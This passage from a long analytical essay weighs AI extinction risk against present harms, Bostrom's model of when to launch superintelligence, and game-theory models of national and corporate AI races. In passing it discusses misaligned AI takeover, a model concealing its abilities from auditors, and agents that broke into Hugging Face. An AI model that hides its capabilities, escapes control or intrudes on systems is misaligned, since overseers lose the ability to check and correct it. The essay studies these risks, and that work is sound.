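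These sums show that people worried about advanced AI have been well funded, but not that the money came from work on present harms, because the overview deliberately leaves out spending on fairness, privacy, jobs and disinformation. Open Philanthropy also funds causes such as global health and farm animal welfare, so money it withheld from AI safety might well have gone to those instead. Work on present harms also continues to attract funding. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for it, though they didn't say over how many years.

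The position paper's best example of political influence is Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme, which placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues call this a direct channel of influence. The placement shows access, but to show distraction they would also need something like a discrimination bill that Heinrich's office dropped to make room for work on extinction risk, and they don't name one.

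Swoboda and colleagues offer evidence that talk of extinction has not drawn attention away from present harms. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit did emphasise existential risk, which they consider natural at an international meeting about shared dangers. Their examples stop in 2024, though, and one of them works for the Future of Life Institute. We also can't tell from the laws that passed which others would have passed if politicians had heard less about extinction. There is little evidence either way about money and political time, and neither Swoboda and colleagues nor AlgorithmWatch compares how legislators spent their time before and after extinction became news.

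### Do the companies benefit?

The heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement, and Lazar and colleagues thought these executives were proposing rules that would strengthen their own position. Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient danger for a company to worry about, because it threatens profits only if everyone dies, when profits would no longer matter. A company can therefore look responsible without paying for the harm its products do now. Talk of AI's enormous power may also attract investors and recruits.

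A 2023 Nature editorial, which Swoboda and colleagues discuss, argued that doomsday talk also fuels a race between nations. If so, this is a problem for people who put extinction first, because many of them also want governments to stop racing. A defence minister who hears that a technology could overpower humanity may conclude that his country should keep away from it or that it must have it first.

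These claims rest mostly on reasoning about motives. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, as extinction became a mainstream topic. Swoboda and colleagues point out that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. They also note that industries facing regulation have usually played down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did. AI companies also disagree about which dangers to stress. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, co-wrote the Noema essay against making extinction a priority, and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, wanted current problems to get full attention.

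In September 2026, AI executives pleaded for someone to slow the whole field. They could have done so out of fear or in the hope that regulation would hold back their rivals, so their pleas don't settle the matter. But a real slowdown would cost their companies money, which counts against the idea that they lose nothing by worrying about extinction. A warning can be true even if it is profitable, so the conflict of interest is a reason to have outsiders check the warning.

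### Should campaigners talk about something else?

Some people who fear extinction have concluded that it's a poor subject for a public campaign. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers wanted to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative.

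Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. People who had to choose mostly chose something else, which makes it harder to believe that extinction has captured the public's attention.

The method ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still influence people. The researchers also didn't observe anyone signing or writing anything. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected their own prospects with political action. Three messages are also a small sample for each theme. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and different wording might have raised the ranking of existential risk.

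Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with harms that people already recognise, then using the pressure this creates to win rules that also cover catastrophic risks. Soares and Yudkowsky object to part of this approach because they think it is dishonest for people to hide their main worry behind job losses or deepfakes. They also expect listeners to notice. In their view, people who argue about an issue they consider secondary tend to sound slightly wrong, and listeners decide that they are confused or hiding something. Soares recalls a dinner at which guests who were concerned about AI brought up terrorism. An elected official replied that he was far more worried about AI that improves itself, becomes superintelligent and wipes everyone out, and that somebody could build it within three years.

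The story is evidence against the idea that politicians can't bear to hear about extinction, but officials who have dinner with AI campaigners aren't typical. The message test doesn't refute Soares, because it measured what would move the public, and his experience is mostly with people in office. The charge of dishonesty applies only to concealment, so a campaigner who cares about both jobs and extinction can honestly begin with jobs, provided she doesn't pretend they are her only reason for being there.

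A broader campaign could also draw attention away from extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, reports the commentator Anton Leicht's fear that a movement trying to address everyone's complaints will end up dropping the issue. The article itself favours a coalition. As an example of the alternative, it describes a San Francisco protest against the AI race that March, which drew at most a couple of hundred people.

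### Slow catastrophes and shared remedies

Concern about present harms and concern about extinction conflict less if present harms can themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. In *Two types of AI existential risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, as when a superintelligent system overpowers humanity. In an accumulative one, smaller harms gradually weaken economic and political institutions until society can no longer recover from a shock. A respondent quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly complained that people wrongly attribute catastrophic risk to rogue AI instead of slow harms to society.

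Loi and colleagues describe such a path, in which human rights violations erode democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can't deal with an existential threat when one arrives. They consider this about as plausible as a collapse caused by misalignment, though they admit that their suspicion of bias against such complicated paths needs more research. Any of these steps might not happen, which is also true of the steps in the argument for AI takeover. Societies have also recovered from dictatorship and mass unemployment. Anyone who calls a present harm existential therefore has to explain why recovery would be impossible this time, or almost any social problem would qualify.

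Some measures would help no matter which kind of catastrophe people fear. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that anger over chatbots' part in teenage suicides could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers, which might later help against catastrophic risks. They concede that the anger might lead only to age limits.

Some of these measures would help more with extinction risk than others. Checking hiring software for racial bias takes different skills from checking whether a model conceals its abilities, so a law on audits has to require both. Incident reporting can cover both kinds of risk more easily, because a regulator could use one register for a chatbot that encouraged a suicide and for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Liability is the least suited to preventing extinction, because it relies on the threat of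 lawsuits, which nobody could bring after an extinction. It could still make companies more careful about small failures that have the same causes as large ones.

Other measures require a choice between reducing present harms and reducing extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic language from training data, which may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Stopping work on superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, would leave today's chatbots and hiring software on the market.

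The hardest case is open release, when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. Richards and colleagues accept that limits on open release make sense if the goal is to stop an AI from spreading beyond human control. But the same limits make it harder for outsiders to see how AI systems work, and may help a few large companies keep the market to themselves. A developer can't publish a model for independent researchers and also keep it from people who would strip out its safeguards. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% may accept less outside scrutiny to reduce that risk, while Richards and colleagues have much less reason to, because they consider rogue AI extremely unlikely to kill everyone.

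## Does equal concern for all people support putting extinction first?

The LessWrong commenter who wanted Anthropic to rank extinction and disempowerment above differences in values called this a "humanist/cosmopolitan stance". Moral cosmopolitanism is the view that every person counts equally, whatever their nationality. It seems to favour putting extinction first, because extinction would kill everyone, while one country's victory in the AI race would mainly benefit that country. If superintelligence made every American rich and did nothing for anybody else, a cosmopolitan would be pleased, but no more than if the same number of Indians got rich instead. She therefore has little reason to accept a higher risk of extinction to determine which country benefits.

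A nationalist also has good reason to fear extinction, since it would kill all his compatriots. But he may accept some danger to everyone for a gain to his own country alone, which a cosmopolitan will not.

This argument assumes that winning mostly shifts benefits from one group of people to another. But if the winner could oppress everyone else forever, a cosmopolitan would care a great deal about who won. Others who start from equal concern for everyone object that delay would cost lives, that those who claim to speak for humanity don't represent it, or that AI could carry on what matters after we are gone.

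### Tyranny and wasted futures

Dictatorships have often ended because the dictator died or because soldiers and officials stopped obeying. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the second weakness, and a regime that used AI systems to carry on its aims might outlast its founder. The result could be lock-in, meaning a situation that is practically impossible to reverse. People everywhere would then have a stake in who built superintelligence first. This moral point holds for any country, while the question of whether one country's lead would prevent such a tyranny belongs to the national-security case.

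How much extinction risk this could justify depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises the better side's chance of winning, if humanity survives, from 50% to 70%, but also raises the risk of extinction from 5% to 10%. Count a future under the better side as 1 and extinction as 0. If a future under the rival would be 90% as good, staying out of the race is worth about 0.90 and racing about 0.87. If it would be a permanent tyranny no better than extinction, staying out is worth about 0.48 and racing 0.63. With these numbers, racing is better only if the rival's future would be less than about three-quarters as good.

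The LessWrong comment refers only to "different people having different values", which covers both the 90% case and permanent tyranny. Most disagreements between governments presumably resemble the 90% case. The comment's ranking looks right for those but may be wrong for permanent tyranny.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, makes a broader argument that doesn't require a tyrant. He separates Surviving, the chance that we avoid extinction or permanent disempowerment, from Flourishing, the value of the future if we do, as a share of the best feasible one. Suppose, as he roughly believes, that we have an 80% chance of surviving but can expect a future only 10% as good as it could be. Removing all the risk would make that future 20 percentage points more likely, which is worth 2% of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible if we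 survive would be worth 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising its quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

On this arithmetic, Flourishing is the bigger problem whenever its figure is lower than the one for Surviving. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Soares get the opposite result. Suppose we have a 5% chance of surviving, and the future if we survive is still 10% as good as it could be. Eliminating the risk of extinction would then add 9.5% of the value of the best future, while perfecting the future after survival would add 4.5%.

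The 10% figure is hard to defend or refute because it depends on how we measure the value of futures. MacAskill thinks that a society like ours, without its worst flaws and with plenty of what we now want, might fall far short of the best we could achieve. Many people would call that society nearly ideal. If they rate it at 90% of the best and expect it to follow if we survive, removing a 20% extinction risk is worth more than twice as much as perfecting the future. MacAskill himself concludes only that work on the two problems is "in the same ballpark of priority", since improving the distant future may be much harder than preventing a catastrophe.

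The obvious reply is that only survivors can improve a disappointing future. That holds if the future is merely mediocre, but not if it is locked in, because people living under a permanent regime couldn't change course. Survival is also a large part of MacAskill's own aim, which is for society to reach a state where existential risk is very low and many different futures remain open. But he adds that a world that barely avoids extinction is likely to be badly coordinated, so the futures that safety work saves may be worse than average.

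A future with enormous amounts of suffering could also be worse than extinction. MacAskill accepts that preventing such futures might be the top priority, depending on one's values and on what we can do about them. Either a misaligned AI or a cruel government could cause such a future. One commenter on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) said they might prefer a misaligned AI to kill everyone rather than face what it would decide to do with humanity. A cosmopolitan who shares this fear can't make preventing extinction her very top priority, but she still has reason to put preventing loss of control over AI first, since it could lead to either outcome.

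### The people who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, mostly from disease and ageing. If superintelligence could cure both, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make extinction a moral priority, examines this problem in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only the effects on people alive today.

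His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of failure is below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

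In practice people could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls by a constant fraction each year, that people die at a rate *m*<sub>0</sub> before the launch (1/40 a year), and that they die at a rate *m*<sub>1</sub> afterwards (1/1,400 a year). The best time to wait is then

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

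where *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait at all.

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of safety work lowers it by 2 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, and four-fifths of them (2% of everyone) would have survived a launch. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the best wait is only 8.1 months. If the risk starts at 50% instead, the best wait is 9.4 years. In both cases, the best time to launch under this formula is when the risk has fallen to about 18.6%, which is nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

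Other assumptions change these waits considerably. Each row of the table below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, and in every row the risk falls by a tenth each year.

| Assumption | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count for 3% less each year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
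| Extra years of life matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The best time to launch also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If waiting never made AI any safer, launching at once would be best in the basic model even at a 95% risk, because people would die during the wait. If the risk started at 20% and halved every year, the best wait would be 2.6 years.

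The eight-month answer depends heavily on the assumed death rate. A rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan but implies that many people die far too early. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites amount to about 0.75% of the world's population each year, because most people are young or middle-aged. At that rate, waiting a year means that 0.6% of people miss a successful launch, but it lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. Under his formula, it is then best to wait until the risk is about 6%, which takes eleven years instead of eight months. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Delay still does serious harm, but in this case that harm no longer justifies a launch within the year.

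Counting future generations would change the answer even more. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out, and notes that his earlier work found very long delays can be worthwhile if future people count and waiting lowers the risk. In the version he posted on LessWrong, he says that judging the best timing all things considered requires weighing other important factors too.

Equal concern for everyone may seem to favour speed, because the people with the least time left to live are often the worst off. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want AI launched earlier than people who are young and comfortable, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks their people can still expect to die somewhat sooner on average. Someone who thinks seventy years make a full life would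 disagree, since the young would be risking years the old have already had. Bostrom replies that old people value more time. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up no more than one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

The case for speed on behalf of the poor also assumes that they will get the new medicine. Bostrom sets aside the question of which people and countries would benefit most. If a farmer would never receive the medicine, an early AI launch would put her at risk of being killed without benefiting her, so the argument works for her only if somebody ensures that she is treated.

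The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks most people would be appalled if someone offered them a chance of living to 1,000 in return for even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030. He has no survey showing this, but it seems likely. He asks for consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. A vote would make the decision more legitimate, but it wouldn't remove the conflict Bostrom describes, because a majority of healthy people could outvote those who are dying.

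Bostrom favours moving quickly until the system is finished, then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. A company with rivals close behind might be unable to pause. Even someone who accepts his argument about the harm of delay therefore has reason to want less competition at that stage.

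### Who speaks for humanity?

Hardly anybody has asked most of the world's people what they would give up to reduce extinction risk. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to the political scientist Nathan Sears's proposal for a security policy to protect humanity as a whole instead of single nations. They worry about securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Measures meant to save humanity require somebody to decide what humanity needs. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" working within the existing international hierarchy will decide, and that powerful states will pass off their own interests as everyone's.

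They argue that people who spoke for humanity or civilisation often excluded others as "savages" who belonged to nature, and committed great violence in the name of humanity or civilisation. Treating everyone as one threatened population can also hide that some people do far more than others to create a danger, and that some are far more exposed to it.

They add that a risk places fewer limits on emergency powers than a threat does. An emergency might end once a direct, close threat passes, but risks can be distant and uncertain, so there may always be another possibility to guard against. Their main example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, the idea that some future invention might let a few people destroy civilisation. They think the hypothesis leads towards global surveillance and policing that acts before anyone has done anything.

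Hobson and Corry are warning about what could happen. They don't give a case in which measures against existential risk have already produced such an elite, and they don't deny that humanity faces catastrophic dangers. A person in Lagos would die in an extinction just as a person in London would, so he has a real interest in preventing it, even if he has never met the people who talk about it most.

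Hobson and Corry's criticism applies more strongly to remedies for extinction risk. A permanent ban on large AI systems could leave existing companies and countries with their lead, while others lost the chance to catch up. Inspectors could examine data centres in weak countries and leave military ones in strong countries alone. People with little say in these decisions might reasonably prefer a slightly higher risk of extinction to a world government they couldn't remove. Cosmopolitans have to count that preference. But Hobson and Corry work at Cambridge and Leeds, and they can't state it on these people's behalf. Neither can Bostrom.

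A national race doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves the same decisions to officials and executives who answer to even fewer people. Häggström's demand for worldwide consent is a better answer, although no existing institution could organise such a vote.

### AI as our successors

Richard Sutton, who devised many of the methods AI uses to learn from trial and error, thinks that AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably take over from us. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that humanity has no government or shared view that could decide how the world should be run. He also argued that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

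Sutton also says we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and take pride in what they achieve. He describes their arrival as one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

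Cosmopolitanism can extend beyond our species. If AI systems can have lives that matter, concern only for humans may look as narrow as concern only for one's compatriots. Human extinction would then be less of a loss, because AI lives that matter would continue.

Succession could be inevitable without being good, and Sutton accepts that it could turn out badly. Patel pointed out that kinship doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since future Nazis would be human and we still wouldn't want to give them power. Sutton also says that change should be voluntary, not imposed. An AI that killed everyone would fail that condition, so even he has a reason to oppose the kind of succession feared by people who put extinction first.

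In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares replies that he shares the broad sympathies behind this view. He would welcome a future full of strange minds enjoying themselves in ways he couldn't understand, but he expects misaligned AI to produce a bleak and empty one. *Cosmopolitan value* likewise describes alignment theorists who grew up on stories of friendly aliens and mistreated robots, and insist they are cosmopolitans too. On this account, the disagreement is mostly about what goals AI systems will have, and only partly about whether non-human lives can matter.

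Soares predicts that worthwhile values won't arise by default. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the essay, summarised Yudkowsky's version of the argument, which is that people became kind for many particular reasons, such as needing to trade favours and using empathy to understand one another. On this view, aliens might have followed a similar path, but training an AI would almost certainly not repeat it.

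Christiano accepted the essay's narrow claim that AI won't automatically have cosmopolitan values, but he objected to the further idea that it would care so little about people that it would kill them all. Humans care a little about the wishes of weaker creatures, and humans are the only example we have, so he saw no basis for being nearly certain that AI wouldn't. Even a tiny amount of concern might be enough, because leaving us alive could take only a trillionth of an AI's resources. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

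Soares doubted that humans have this sort of kindness. He might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if he could spend the money on turning them into wiser creatures that understood friendship. An AI might "help" us in the same spirit, with results we would consider as bad as death. Christiano answered that most people who wanted to help someone would ask what that person wanted, and would stop if the person hated the plan. This is reasonable for ordinary human kindness, but our treatment of farm animals suggests that such kindness is unreliable towards creatures who can't resist.

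Neither of them can settle the matter by pointing to humans, because humans are only one species and were not made by training. A cosmopolitan therefore shouldn't be confident that AI successors would be worthless. But relying on them to be good would risk the lives of more than eight billion people, most of whom would presumably want a say in the decision.

### Which objections change the ranking?

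Preventing permanent tyranny can matter more than preventing extinction if a particular winner of the AI race would bring a future about as bad as extinction, or worse, and racing would make that winner much less likely. Ordinary differences in values between competitors would not make a future nearly that bad. If MacAskill is right that most futures in which humanity survives are badly flawed, preventing extinction no longer clearly comes first, because improving those futures is roughly as important.

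The harm caused by delay weakens the case for very long pauses. It reverses the ranking of extinction above other concerns only for someone who counts just the people alive today, expects superintelligence to lengthen their lives enormously, and thinks waiting would make it little safer. Hobson and Corry's criticism does not change the ranking, but it gives cosmopolitans a reason to reject some ways of acting on it. The hope for AI successors weakens the argument based on future generations, but the deaths of people alive today would be just as bad.

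A critic can't simply add these objections together, because the harm from delay matters most if future people don't count, while wasted futures and worthy successors matter most if they do. Only the danger of tyranny gives a cosmopolitan a strong reason to care which country wins.

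## How could caring who wins make catastrophe more likely?

Making an AI system safe takes time because developers have to test it and fix the faults they find. Two rival developers who each think the other's victory would be terrible both have a reason to skip some of that work to finish first. Each may then take risks that it wouldn't take alone, even though a catastrophe would be just as bad for both. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this happens.

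### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so every precaution makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

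A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All *n* teams choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it, so the cut brings a gain of ε*se*/µ. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, at

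*s* = µ/(*en*)

If that comes to 1 or more, they take full precautions.

With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams take full precautions and the chance falls to zero. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases, but in the second the teams mind losing less. A higher µ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than skimping on safety.

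Armstrong and colleagues also consider what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest always wins, but its safety level can be no higher than Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it were more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. The table shows the chance of disaster from their formulas when µ = 1.

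| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. Adding teams increases the risk here, but in other cases it can reduce it. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from about 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

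Danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. But with two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it is lower when the teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own than when each knows only its own. The abstract's claim that danger grows the more teams know about these capabilities is therefore too simple.

Armstrong and colleagues' claim that "friendly teams make friendly AIs" also needs qualifying. If there are two teams, µ is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, their formula still gives a risk of about 33% as enmity approaches zero. A team that took more care would let a less capable and less careful rival win. So people can race because they fear others are careless, even if they hardly mind the others' values. Anthropic's founders seem to have had this fear about OpenAI.

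The model caps enmity at 1, but some people may feel more. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials who think this way about AI would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

### Two countries deciding whether to race

Unlike the teams in that model, a government can decline to race. In an illustration with invented numbers, two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, the result is worth 70 to each. Winning is worth 100, a rival's win is worth 20, and catastrophe is worth 0. A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. The probability of catastrophe is 0.1 with one racer and 0.2 with two.

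If its rival holds back, a country that races has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 100, so racing is worth 90 on average, compared with 70 for holding back too. If the rival races, holding back is worth only 18, which is 90% of 20. Racing as well is worth 48, which is an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by 60, the average of 100 and 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up with 48 when they could have had 70.

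Now suppose both countries value either side's win at 75. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 67.5 and holding back is worth 70. If the rival races, racing is worth 60 and holding back is worth 67.5. Holding back is better in both cases, so neither country races and there is no risk of catastrophe.

The third case uses the first set of values but with higher risks, 0.35 with one racer and 0.5 with two. Racing alone is worth 65, so each country does better to hold back if the other does. But if the other races, holding back is worth 13 and racing is worth 30. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a rabbit if they don't trust each other to stay.

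| Case | Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 100, rival's win 20, risks 0.1 and 0.2 | Hold back | 70 | 18 |
| | Race | 90 | 48 |
| Either win 75, risks 0.1 and 0.2 | Hold back | 70 | 67.5 |
| | Race | 67.5 | 60 |
| Win 100, rival's win 20, risks 0.35 and 0.5 | Hold back | 70 | 13 |
| | Race | 65 | 30 |

The second case lowers both the value a country places on winning and its fear of the rival's win. Restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does only if both change. If the country stops fearing its rival's win but still values its own at 100, it should race whatever the rival does. If it values its own win at 75 but still fears the rival's, it faces a stag hunt.

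The result also depends on the second racer adding to the danger. If the risk were 0.1 no matter how many countries raced, a country that valued a win by either country at 75 would gain nothing by holding back once its rival had started.

The value of 70 for mutual restraint matters just as much. Someone who agrees with Bostrom that many people would die because of delay might set it at 40. Both countries would then prefer racing each other, valued at 48, to mutual restraint.

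The example also assumes that both governments agree about the risk. Suppose one accepts the higher figures and the other the lower ones. The optimistic government will race whatever the other does, which gives the worried one reason to race too, because 30 is better than 13. One government's optimism can therefore start a race that the other thinks has an even chance of ending in catastrophe.

These sums leave out other countries, whose people would also die in a catastrophe. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) points out that governments in an arms race often take risks with the citizens of adversaries and neutral countries. For instance, criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons that the American government developed. If a race is too dangerous for the two countries in it, it's worse for a third country that can't win.

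### Is AI an arms race at all?

In an ordinary arms race, someone can come out ahead. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, argued in Time in 2023 that AI is different because the winner may be the AI itself. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person thinks Bob might sprint, so he decides to sprint himself, reasoning that he would be more careful than Bob. The ice may then break under them all.

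Grace thinks the best choice depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how bad it is to come second, and how much danger each extra competitor adds. The example above includes numbers for the last two. She also notes that people can talk to one another, make commitments and check whether others keep them, so even a real prisoner's dilemma need not end in disaster. The competitors' interests can also differ from everyone else's. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most of us, but it matters to researchers and investors who want fame and money.

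A LessWrong post from August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely doom must be before racing alone stops being worthwhile. If winning would be a gain of *W* and doom a loss of *D*, compared with nobody building superintelligence, the threshold is *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. In the two-country example, a win is 30 better than restraint and catastrophe is 70 worse, so the threshold is 30%. The formula doesn't include the value of a rival's win, so the fear of losing can't by itself turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. That fear still gives each side a reason to race if it expects the other to.

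The post argues that AI company leaders, given their own beliefs, should think cooperation is possible. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have given no figure but say it isn't zero. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how the leaders compare the outcomes. One commenter points out that superintelligence might save a leader from ageing and death. A leader who expects to die without it may consider doom only slightly worse than the status quo, and would then accept a risk well above 10%.

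In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about governments. The usual case for racing rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that these assumptions also make a race extremely dangerous, because a rival that cares about survival won't wait for another state to gain such an advantage. They call the result a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the better choice for both sides if each can trust the other. A government that thinks superintelligence will be easy to control and its rival will be too timid to attack could accept both assumptions and still want to race.

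People who treat AI as a race also assume that being first matters a great deal. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that American car policy isn't about beating China in a "car race". He suspects that people borrowed the phrase "AI race" from writers who expected a technological singularity, and repeated it without questioning the assumption behind it. If AI is more like cars, the 100 for winning and the 20 for losing would both be closer to the middle, and there would be much less reason to race.

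### RAND's version

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models restraint differently. It describes a game in which one of two countries is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that pays less attention to risk. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers harm from misuse, misalignment and war.

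A country that accelerates against a baseline rival raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it's less than *c*, each country should keep to the baseline as long as the other does. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, the threshold is *c* = 20. So despite their paper's title, Abraham and colleagues don't conclude that the race is always a prisoner's dilemma.

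They agree that, as in the two-country example, a smaller gap between winning and losing makes restraint easier. But in their model, restraint is never the better choice if the rival accelerates, because *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so joining in adds no harm. They list this assumption among their limitations and say the game would change if a second racer added to the danger.

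They also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p*. Until it arrives, both countries earn money from ordinary AI. If each country has to fix its pace at the start, both can keep to the baseline if

(1 − *p*)/*p* × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

where *C* is what a country earns per round when both go carefully, and *F* is what it earns when it accelerates alone. Suppose the expression in square brackets is 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to earn at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 10 more. Cooperation is therefore harder when people think AGI is close. The condition is also demanding because *C* has to exceed *F* whenever the expression in brackets is positive, and a country that speeds up will often have better products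 to sell.

If countries can respond to each other, the threat of an all-out race can deter cheating. When AGI seems far off, this works if both countries can see who is cheating and earn more by going carefully together than by racing each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), adds dangers that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

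### What race framing adds

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, consider the dangers of race framing separately from those of an actual race, because either can exist without the other. An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety, whether or not anyone calls it a race. Race framing can do harm only by changing what people believe or want.

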